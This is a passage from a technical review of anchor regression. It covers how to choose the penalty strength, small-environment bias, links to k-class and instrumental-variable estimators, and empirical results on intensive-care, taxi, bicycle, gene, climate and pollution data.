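This is an ordinary lasso on the transformed data, and it sets many coefficients to zero. The lasso penalty limits overfitting to the sample, so $\lambda$ (relative to $n$) should shrink as data accumulate. The anchor penalty, with strength $\gamma$, protects against shifts, which do not get smaller with more data.

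For environment labels, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound the error of a version that gives every environment equal weight. Let $k$ be the number of non-zero coefficients in $b^\gamma$ and $n_{\min}$ the number of patients in the smallest environment. With a suitable $\lambda$, the worst-case risk of the estimate exceeds the minimum, with high probability, by at most a constant times

$$\frac{k\,(\log d + \log m)}{n_{\min}} .$$

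The proof assumes that the noise is normal, the covariates are not too collinear, and $k$ is small compared with $\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, up to logarithmic factors. The constant depends on $\gamma$, the variances of the covariates and the residual, and the size of the environment means. The number of covariates enters only through its logarithm, so thousands of them can be manageable if only a few matter.

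The ordinary lasso has a similar bound, $k\log d/n$, which depends on the total sample size $n$. With 20 hospitals of 500 patients each, $n$ is 20 times $n_{\min}$, so the anchor bound has a rate at least 20 times worse. Adding a hospital with ten patients makes the anchor bound about 50 times larger again, although the data from the first 20 are unchanged. The bound is a poor guide to how much one small hospital harms the estimate, because the proof controls the errors of all the environment means at once, through the least precise one.

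### Why small environments cap the penalty

A direct calculation of the bias is more informative. For a fixed predictor $b$, the sample mean residual $\hat\mu_e(b)$ equals the true mean $\mu_e(b)$ plus an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2(b)/n_e$, where $n_e$ is the number of patients in environment $e$. Squaring and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu_e(b)^2\big] = \mu_e(b)^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2(b)}{n_e} .$$

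The penalty is thus positive even if the hospitals do not differ at all. The sample variance within a hospital, computed with divisor $n_e$, is too small by the same amount. If all environments have the same size, the expected objective is

$$\Big(1 + \frac{\gamma - 1}{n_e}\Big)\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2 .$$

Dividing by the factor in brackets does not change the minimiser, so this is population anchor regression with strength

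$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\gamma\,n_e}{n_e + \gamma - 1} .$$

However large $\gamma$ is, $\gamma_{\text{eff}}$ stays below $n_e$, the limit that Londschien gives. A large $\gamma$ multiplies the noise in the hospital means along with the shifts, and the ratio between the two never exceeds $n_e$.

Suppose there are many hospitals with ten patients each, half of them with a glucose shift of $+1$ and half with $-1$, and otherwise as in the two-hospital example. As the number of hospitals grows, the estimates converge to these values:

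| $\gamma$ set by the modeller | Effective strength | Coefficient obtained | Coefficient intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.17 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| ∞ | 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

Adding patients to each hospital removes this error, but adding more ten-patient hospitals does not. A modeller who wants an effective strength $g$ below $n_e$ can set $\gamma = g(n_e - 1)/(n_e - g)$, which is 9 for $g = 5$ and $n_e = 10$. With ten patients per hospital, no finite $\gamma$ gives an effective strength of 10 or more.

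The bias also inflates the worst-case risk computed from the sample. In this example, the causal coefficient has a risk of 5 under any glucose shift, but its sample objective averages 14.5 at $\gamma = 20$.

The obvious correction is to subtract the unbiased estimate $\hat\sigma_e^2(b)/(n_e - 1)$ from each squared mean residual. As Londschien notes, the objective is then no longer convex in $b$. With equal-sized environments it becomes

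$$\Big(1 - \frac{\gamma}{n_e - 1}\Big)\sum_e w_e\,\hat\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\,\hat\mu_e(b)^2 .$$

Below $\gamma = n_e - 1$ the corrected objective is still convex, but it is just ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$. Above that value the first coefficient is negative ($-1.22$ at $n_e = 10$ and $\gamma = 20$), so more residual variance within hospitals lowers the objective. Some combination of covariates may have the same sample mean in every hospital, and one always does when there are at least as many covariates as hospitals. Putting more weight on that combination leaves the second sum unchanged and lowers the first without limit, so the objective then has no minimum.

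The correction does no harm when the predictor is already fitted, so a modeller can fit it with the plain objective and then use the corrected squared means on fresh data to estimate its worst-case risk.

### Choosing the anchor and the weights

The anchor determines the directions of the robustness set. Using the hospital as anchor protects the predictor against differences between hospitals, and using the month of admission protects it against differences between months. Finer groups may reveal more directions, but they contain fewer patients. With $q$ anchor columns and constant noise variance $\sigma^2$, the bias of the penalty is $\gamma\sigma^2 q/n$, so the cap on $\gamma$ is about $n/q$. For 10,000 patients in 20 hospitals, the cap is 500. Splitting each hospital by month gives 240 groups and a cap of about 42, and splitting again by day of the week gives 1,680 groups and a cap of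 about 6.

If every patient had a separate label, the projection would reproduce the residuals exactly, so the strength $\gamma$ would multiply the whole objective and the estimate would be OLS for every $\gamma$. At the other extreme, coding the date as a single number uses one column and allows a very high cap, but it captures only a linear trend, so a winter peak that returns every year would go mostly unpenalized.

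Choosing the weights involves a similar trade-off. Equal weights extend the robustness set towards the shifts of small hospitals, but give more influence to imprecise means. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the cap is the average hospital size under the original weights and the harmonic mean, which small hospitals pull down, under equal weights. For 20 hospitals with 500 patients each and one with ten, the caps are 477 and 150, respectively.

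Leaving the ten-patient hospital out of the penalty raises the cap to 500. But if no other hospital had unusual blood pressure, leaving it out also makes blood pressure an unseen direction. Whether to keep it depends on whether future hospitals might resemble it, and we cannot judge that from its sample size.

### k-class estimators and weak instruments

Econometricians met the same problems much earlier, in estimating causal coefficients. The k-class estimator with parameter $\kappa$ minimises

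$$(1 - \kappa)\,\|\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b\|^2 + \kappa\,\|\Pi(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2 .$$

Dividing by $1 - \kappa$ gives the anchor objective with $\gamma = 1/(1-\kappa)$, or $\kappa = (\gamma - 1)/\gamma$. OLS has $\kappa = 0$, anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has $\kappa = 0.8$, and two-stage least squares has $\kappa = 1$. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* also lets some anchors serve as predictors, which is useful if their values are known in the new environment.

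*A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) shows that, with strong instruments, a k-class estimator converges to the causal coefficient if $\kappa$ tends to 1. The usual normal approximation around that coefficient holds if $1 - \kappa$ also vanishes faster than $1/\sqrt n$, so that $\gamma$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$. Anchor regression instead keeps $\gamma$ fixed as $n$ grows, because it estimates the robust predictor for shifts of a given strength.

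Values of $\kappa$ above 1 push the estimate away from OLS, which offsets the bias of two-stage least squares towards OLS. The limited information maximum likelihood estimator does this when there are more instruments than covariates. In the example with ten patients per hospital, $\kappa = 10/9$ would remove the bias in the limit. This value corresponds to a negative $\gamma$ and gives the residual variance within hospitals a negative weight, as the correction above does for large $\gamma$.

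An instrument is weak if it explains little of the variation in the covariates compared with sampling noise. The usual measure is the first-stage F-statistic, which comes from regressing the covariate on the instrument. According to Londschien's guide, a widely used rule is that this statistic should exceed 10, based on a result of Staiger and Stock for a single instrument and a single covariate. If the expected F-statistic exceeds 10, the bias of two-stage least squares is at most 10% of that of OLS, and nominal 95% confidence intervals cover the truth at least 85% of the time. In the example with many small hospitals, the F-statistic averages about $1 + n_e/2$. This is 6 with ten patients per hospital and 10 with 18 patients, and the limit of the two-stage estimate falls from 1.17 to 1.10.

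With only one or two weak instruments, the larger problem is that two-stage least squares divides by a number close to zero, so its estimates can be far off. Anchor regression at a moderate $\gamma$ avoids this because the variation within environments keeps the denominator away from zero. *Distributionally Robust Instrumental Variables Estimation* (Qu and Kwon, 2024) stabilises two-stage least squares by adding a ridge-type penalty. The resulting estimator remains consistent for the causal coefficient with a fixed penalty, provided the penalty stays below a limit set by the quality of the instruments.

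Weak anchors remain uninformative even when the estimate is stable at moderate $\gamma$. If the hospitals' mean glucose differed from the average by only 0.2 units, protecting against a shift of 2 units would require $\gamma = 100$. No choice of $\gamma$ provides this protection with fewer than about 100 patients per hospital.

### PULSE: choosing the strength by a test

*Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* proposes a k-class estimator that picks $\kappa$ from the data. The procedure starts from OLS and tests whether the residuals are uncorrelated with the anchor. If the test rejects, it raises the penalty until the test no longer does. For hospital labels, this amounts to testing whether the mean residual is the same in every hospital. A related test, due to Anderson and Rubin, uses the statistic

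$$\frac{n - q}{q}\cdot\frac{\|\Pi(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2}{\|(I - \Pi)(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2} .$$

Raising $\gamma$ never increases the numerator or decreases the denominator, so a simple search along the path finds the point where the test stops rejecting. The resulting coefficient vector is also the best predictor on the training data among all those that pass the test. If no vector passes, the procedure gives a warning, since the model is probably wrong. With weak instruments the test rarely rejects, so PULSE stays close to OLS. In simulations, its estimates varied less than those of two-stage least squares.

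PULSE chooses a strength that depends on the sample size, which is a problem for robust prediction. In the two-hospital example, suppose the sample moments equal their population values and the test has a 5% level. PULSE then returns OLS with 20 patients in total, and uses $\gamma \approx 3.3$ with 100, about 13 with 1,000 and about 44 with 10,000. The strength grows roughly as $\sqrt n$, but the shift at a future hospital does not depend on how many patients the study enrolled. This behaviour suits someone who wants the causal coefficient and needs a stable estimate of it in small samples.

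The cross-validation rule that Berarducci and colleagues use to choose the strength of causal regularisation has a similar property. They split each of the two environments into folds and select the $\gamma$ whose predictor has the smallest penalty on the held-out data. In two simulated examples they selected $\gamma = 9.2$ and $\gamma = 1.9$, where $\gamma = 0$ is pooled OLS. With known moments, the penalty is smallest in the limit of infinite $\gamma$, so the rule selects a finite value only because of sampling error. The selected value therefore reflects how precisely one can estimate the predictor in that limit, and does not account for the accuracy lost in unshifted environments.

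### Subject knowledge

A modeller who can specify the largest plausible shift $v$ can set $\gamma = v^\top T_{XX}^{-1}v$. For example, if mean glucose has a standard deviation of 1 unit across hospitals, and the modeller expects no new hospital to differ from the average by more than 3 units, then $\gamma = 9$. This is the only rule here that can allow for shifts larger than any in the data.

The rule assumes that the anchor acts only on the covariates and that the new shift lies in a direction seen in the training data. If hospitals also differ in nursing, a range for glucose alone does not determine $\gamma$.

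Small samples also distort it. With ten patients per hospital, noise in the means raises the estimated second moment of the shifts from 1 to about 1.2, so the formula gives 7.5 instead of 9. The effective strength is only 4.5, which covers shifts up to 2.1 units rather than 3. One should first subtract the noise from the estimate of $T_{XX}$ and then allow for the cap.

### Cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation assigns patients to folds at random, so the same hospitals appear in training and validation in about the same proportions. It therefore estimates the pooled risk $W(b) + T(b)$. OLS ($\gamma = 1$) minimises this risk, so cross-validation selects a $\gamma$ near 1, apart from sampling error. In the two-hospital example, the pooled risk is 3.67 at $\gamma = 1$, 4.10 at $\gamma = 5$ and 4.66 at $\gamma = 20$. This ranking is correct for new patients at the same hospitals.

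Holding out whole hospitals does not by itself change this. If the held-out hospitals are as varied as the rest, a given predictor's average risk across them is again $W(b) + T(b)$. The criterion has to depend on the errors in the badly predicted hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing a quantile, such as 90%, and splitting the data so that each anchor level appears only in training or only in validation. For each $\gamma$, one computes the mean squared error in every held-out environment, takes the chosen quantile of these errors, and averages it over the folds. One then selects the $\gamma$ with the lowest average.

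This assumes that future environments will differ from one another as past ones did, and it needs many environments. With ten hospitals, the 90% quantile depends on the worst one or two. If the hospitals are small, the quantile also reflects chance as much as shifts. In the example, the causal coefficient has a risk of 5 in every hospital, but with ten patients in each, a tenth of the hospitals would show a mean squared error above 8 by chance. Holding out the most extreme hospitals instead of a random set tests extrapolation more directly, but it leaves even fewer environments for the evaluation.

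### The Gaussian quantile result

For normally distributed shifts, anchor regression with $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95% quantile of the risk across hospitals, as shown earlier. One could therefore choose a quantile and set $\gamma$ from it, without cross-validation. For the 90% and 99% quantiles, $\gamma$ is 2.71 and 6.63.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove this for anchors that are jointly normal with $X$ and $Y$, and for environment labels if the noise has the same distribution in every environment. With labels, each environment counts as one draw from the distribution of shifts, so the result requires weighting the environments equally.

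These values of $\gamma$ depend heavily on the shifts being normally distributed. If every hospital has a shift of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, as in the two-hospital example, all hospitals have the same risk and $\gamma = 1$ minimises every quantile, so setting $\gamma = 3.84$ loses accuracy without any benefit. Heavy tails matter mainly at high quantiles. For shifts with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the 95% value is 3.4, slightly below the normal value of 3.84, but the 99% value is 11.4 instead of 6.63. Finite samples also change which quantile is minimised. With ten patients per environment, setting $\gamma = 3.84$ gives an effective strength of 3.0, which corresponds to the 92% quantile. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using this result to choose $\gamma$ in practice and prefer cross-validation with held-out environments.

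### A few labelled test cases

If outcomes are known for some patients at the new hospital, one can fit the path on the old data and pick the $\gamma$ that best predicts their outcomes. This requires no assumption about the size of the shift. It can work with few patients because it selects a single number instead of refitting all the coefficients.

The number of patients needed to tell two estimators apart depends on the shift. In the two-hospital example, if the new hospital has a shift of 4, the risks of OLS and anchor regression at $\gamma = 5$ differ by 5.0, and with about five patients that difference is twice its standard error. If there is no shift, OLS is better by only 0.8, and reaching the same ratio takes about 30 patients.

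The labelled patients must be typical of those the hospital will treat later, and a sample from one ward or one winter may not be. The selected $\gamma$ is also not guaranteed to work well at the next hospital. If blood pressure shifts but never did in training, every predictor on the path may do badly, and selecting among them with the labelled patients can only find the least bad one.

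## Results on real data

Londschien and colleagues applied anchor regression to the nine intensive-care databases described in the background section, in a study published as a preprint in 2025 and in a journal in 2026. They call it the largest application of the method to date. It is also the most informative test of the method on real data, because it has several very different test environments and compares each result with ordinary fitting on the same data.

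### Intensive care: the design

The four outcomes are two laboratory values and two events. The laboratory values are the logarithm of creatinine (a sign of kidney function) a day ahead and the logarithm of lactate (a sign of poor circulation) four hours ahead. The events are acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within eight hours. Each task has 100 to 200 covariates, which summarise the patient's recent measurements and treatments.

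Londschien and colleagues identified three databases in advance as especially unlike the rest: NWICU, which has sparser records from 12 hospitals around Chicago; PICdb, from a children's hospital in China; and Zigong, which contains 2,583 Chinese patients with suspected infections. They used these three only for testing and trained the models on the other six, the core databases. To test on a core database, they trained on the remaining five. The anchor is the database label. The baseline is the same model at $\gamma = 1$, which is ordinary boosted trees or an ordinary linear model with lasso and ridge penalties, fitted to the pooled data.

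The labels of six databases provide only five contrasts, so even the linear guarantee covers shifts in at most five directions in a space of 100 or more dimensions.

### Where the penalty helped

For creatinine, the mean squared error fell by these amounts at favourable values of $\gamma$ above 1:

| Target database | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| PICdb | about 3% | 1–3% |
| Zigong, SICdb (Salzburg) | no notable gain reported | 1–3% |
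| eICU (207 US hospitals), MIMIC-III (Boston, 2001–2008) | about 1% | slight |
| HiRID (Switzerland), NWICU | about 1% | no notable gain reported |
| AUMCdb (Amsterdam), MIMIC-IV (Boston, 2008–2022) | no notable gain reported | no notable gain reported |

For kidney injury, models were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model catches more events with fewer false alarms. Boosting with the anchor penalty raised this area by about 4% on PICdb and about 1% on some of the other databases. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on some databases, often the three unusual ones. Londschien and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not uniformly positive. On Amsterdam and MIMIC-IV, ordinary pooled training predicted creatinine about as well as training with the anchor penalty in both versions.

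Some of the test samples are also small. The Zigong test set for creatinine has about 270 patients, so chance may account for part of a gain of 1–3%.

To judge whether such percentages matter, they asked how many patients from the target database a model trained only on those patients would need to reach the same error. For boosted trees on MIMIC-III, and for the linear model on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, a good choice of $\gamma$ roughly doubled this number. Error falls slowly once a model has thousands of patients, so a 1% reduction can be equivalent to doubling the local data. On PICdb, however, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matches the outside models. With so few patients, each additional one reduces the error a lot, so the 3% gain is equivalent to adding relatively few.

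Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most on the most dissimilar databases. This holds for the percentages, but PICdb, clearly the most dissimilar database, gained relatively little in the number of patients that the outside data are worth. If the penalty at best doubles that number, the pooled model without the penalty already provides at least about half of the outside data's value.

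### The strength that a hospital could have chosen

The gains above come from curves of error against $\gamma$, computed using the target's outcomes. Each curve includes ordinary fitting as one value of $\gamma$, so the error at the best $\gamma$ can never exceed the baseline's.

To choose $\gamma$ without those outcomes, Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and minimised the average error on the databases left out. This typically selected a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. The hospitals with the most to gain would therefore have received only part of the improvement. The selected values are small because averaging errors over held-out environments favours a $\gamma$ near 1, as the previous section explains. Minimising the error in the worst held-out database would not easily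 fix this, because the databases differ much more in how predictable their patients' outcomes are than in anything the penalty can change.

Subject knowledge is also hard to use in choosing $\gamma$. In the linear models, raising the lasso and ridge penalties tenfold lowered the best $\gamma$ by a factor of about ten, so $\gamma$ cannot simply be read as the squared size of the expected shift relative to past ones. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this dependence on the penalties.

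### How additive the hospital shifts are

Children have less muscle than adults and therefore less creatinine. The average log creatinine is $-0.38$ in PICdb and between 0.05 and 0.27 in the other eight databases. MIMIC-III is the only core database that includes newborns, so a model can learn little from the training data about how the relationships change with age. If the equation for creatinine itself differs in children, the shift is not additive.

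In one case, the definition of the response differs between datasets. PICdb and Zigong rarely record mean arterial pressure, so Londschien and colleagues had to use a looser rule there for deciding that a patient did not have circulatory failure. A shift in the covariates cannot describe this change.

Londschien and colleagues also tried other anchors for predicting lactate. One combined the database with the type of admission, insurance, ward and year, another used diagnosis codes, and a third used the individual patient. With each anchor, the linear model improved on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb at some $\gamma$ above 1. Staff usually assign diagnosis codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on the course of the illness and violate the definition of an anchor. Londschien and colleagues take the improvement despite this as a sign that the method tolerates such violations, which would help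 anyone without a valid anchor. But improvement with every anchor also makes the study weaker evidence for the theorem. If the penalty helps with almost any grouping of the data, it may be working partly as general regularisation, whether or not the groups reveal how hospitals differ.

### How many local patients make outside data unnecessary

A hospital that has outcomes for some of its own patients can use them to adjust an outside model. For the linear version, Londschien and colleagues fitted the local data with a penalty on the squared distance between the new coefficients and those of the outside model. For the trees, they kept the splits and replaced each leaf value with a weighted average of the old value and one fitted to local patients. They drew 20 random samples at each size, using 25, 35, 50 and more patients, and chose $\gamma$ and the weight of the outside model by cross-validation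 on the local patients.

With very few local patients, the unchanged outside model predicted best. With more local patients, the adjusted model predicted better than the unchanged one. As the number grew further, a model trained only on local patients predicted better than both, and the outside data no longer helped.

The value of the outside data varied widely between hospitals and outcomes. For the core databases other than SICdb, the outside data were worth about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients and stopped being useful once about 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For creatinine and lactate on PICdb, the outside data were worth only about 100 local patients. Londschien and colleagues cite similar values of several thousand local patients for a large foundation model trained on intensive-care data.

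The study extrapolates some of the larger numbers from fitted curves because the Amsterdam database has too few patients. It has usable creatinine outcomes for 8,946 patients from 14 years, which is below the range at which outside data become unnecessary. At that rate, a hospital would need more than 15 years to collect 10,000 such patients, so outside data would remain useful to most single hospitals for a long time, with or without the anchor penalty.

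### New York taxis

Londschien (2026) tested CVaR anchor regression, the version that penalises the worst environments, on taxi fares. The task is to predict the logarithm of the total amount paid from trip distance, trip duration, hour, weekday, number of passengers, rate code and payment type. The training data are 6,033,360 yellow-taxi trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as the anchor. The test data are 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, early in the pandemic.

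He fitted linear models, boosted trees and a neural network with three hidden layers, each with several values of $\gamma$ and of the tail fraction $\alpha$. He then compared the mean error over the zones with the average error in the worst tenth, weighting zones by their number of trips. For all three kinds of predictor, lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the error in the worst tenth at about the same mean error. Among fits with similar means, the improvement extended to roughly the worst fifth of the zones.

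The gain is therefore in the worst environments, and the average is nearly unchanged. Because the gain is over ordinary anchor regression, it supports using a tail average more than it supports choosing anchor regression over least squares. Londschien presents the results as curves and does not give the gain as a percentage.

He also chose which fits to compare by matching their mean error in April. Someone working in July 2019 could have fitted the same models but not matched them this way. For the neural network, however, he chose among the versions saved during training by a rule that was available in advance, keeping the one with the lowest error in the worst tenth of zones on held-out July trips.

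The zones had about 23,000 training trips on average, so the noise in a typical zone's mean residual is negligible. It is less clear whether differences between zones are a good guide to the pandemic, because the anchor describes differences between places, while the test shift happened over time, mostly in places that the training data already covered. The penalty can help if the pandemic changed trips in ways that already distinguished one zone from another in July, for example by making them faster. The premise that the shift leaves the equation for the outcome unchanged probably holds better here than in the hospitals. A taxi meter applies a fixed tariff to distance and time, so much of the equation for the fare stayed the same when traffic disappeared, though tips, which are also part of the total, may well have changed.

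### Bicycles and genes

The original anchor regression paper contains two data examples. The first uses 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The covariates are temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and each day is a separate level of the anchor. The data form five consecutive blocks, each of which serves once as the test set for a model trained on the other four.

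As $\gamma$ increased, the error fell on the worst-predicted days and rose slightly on the best-predicted ones. For the 90% quantile of the daily error, the best $\gamma$ was about 2 and gave an error 10% lower than least squares. This improvement again relies on hindsight, because the best $\gamma$ was chosen using the held-out days. The Gaussian formula from the previous section gives 2.71 for this quantile, which is fairly close. For the 5% quantile it gives 0.004, while the best value was about 0.35.

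Bicycle rentals also vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the weather, so the day is not a valid instrument. With about 24 observations per day, the effective strength cannot exceed about 24.

The second example concerns replication instead of prediction. It uses gene activity in 13 human tissues to test whether the genes most strongly associated with a target gene in one tissue also rank highest in another. The anchors include sex, the genotyping platform and estimates of hidden sources of variation. For each of 200 randomly chosen target genes, the analysis ranked the other genes by the smallest absolute value that their coefficient took as $\gamma$ went from 0 to 1. These rankings agreed across tissues more often than those from a lasso fitted after removing the effect of the anchors.

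Despite the better agreement, the models could not predict in a new tissue. The lasso explained 37% of the variance on average within a tissue, but in a different tissue it did slightly worse than predicting the mean. Some anchors were computed partly from the gene data, so they were not truly external.

### Climate attribution

The clearest agreement with the theory comes from simulated climates. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, predicted the warming influence of carbon dioxide, called its forcing, from maps of annual temperature. A stronger or weaker sun also changes these maps, so the anchor is the solar forcing. In the training data, the solar constant varied by up to 6 watts per square metre in either direction, and in the hardest test by 25. The root mean square errors, in watts per square metre, were:

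| Predictor | Normal sun | Strong solar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Anchor regression with a ridge penalty, $\gamma = 100$ | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The anchor penalty raises the squared error by 62% under a normal sun and lowers it by 78% under the strong changes. If the squared error grows in proportion to the square of the solar change, as the linear model implies, the two predictors are equally good at a change of about 5 watts per square metre, which is close to the largest change in the training data. Covering a change of 25 requires a $\gamma$ of at least $(25/6)^2 \approx 17$, so $\gamma = 100$ was more than enough.

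The example also shows how a robust predictor can differ from a causal one. In these simulations, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year whatever the temperature, so temperature has no effect on the forcing and its causal coefficient is zero. A predictor with that coefficient would make the same prediction for every temperature map. Anchor regression relies less on the pattern of warming that the sun produces but still uses the rest of the map.

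This test was favourable to the method because Székely and colleagues made the training data by scaling down the average solar pattern from the strong simulations, which guaranteed that the test shift lay in a direction seen in training. They compared only two values of $\gamma$ here, which illustrates the trade-off but does not show how to find a good value without test data. They also applied the method across an archive of climate models, protecting predictions of greenhouse-gas forcing against changes in aerosols, and predictions of aerosol forcing against changes in carbon dioxide. They report high accuracy and robustness in both cases.

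### Air pollution

In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021), Oberst and colleagues used hourly pollution readings from five large Chinese cities. Their targeted version of anchor regression achieved the lower average error mentioned earlier. This is little evidence of how well ordinary anchor regression performs, because the ordinary method uses no forecast of the test environment.

### Benchmarks and null results

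Londschien and colleagues cite three large comparisons, published between 2021 and 2024, in which methods for predicting in new environments often failed to beat simple baselines. One examined changes over time in clinical data, and another examined intensive-care models across institutions. These two presumably did not include anchor regression, since Londschien and colleagues believe theirs is the first application of it to medical prediction. Still, given these results, a gain of 1–3% over pooled training seems harder to achieve than it sounds.

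Most of the favourable evidence comes from a small group of researchers. People who wrote the original paper also worked on the intensive-care, climate and pollution studies, and the taxi study is by a researcher who worked with one of them on the intensive-care data. This is common for a young method, but it leaves open how well anchor regression performs when people with no stake in it choose the data and tune the baselines. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, who were proposing a competing method, found that anchor regression could do worse than least squares in the gene-knockdown experiment described earlier.
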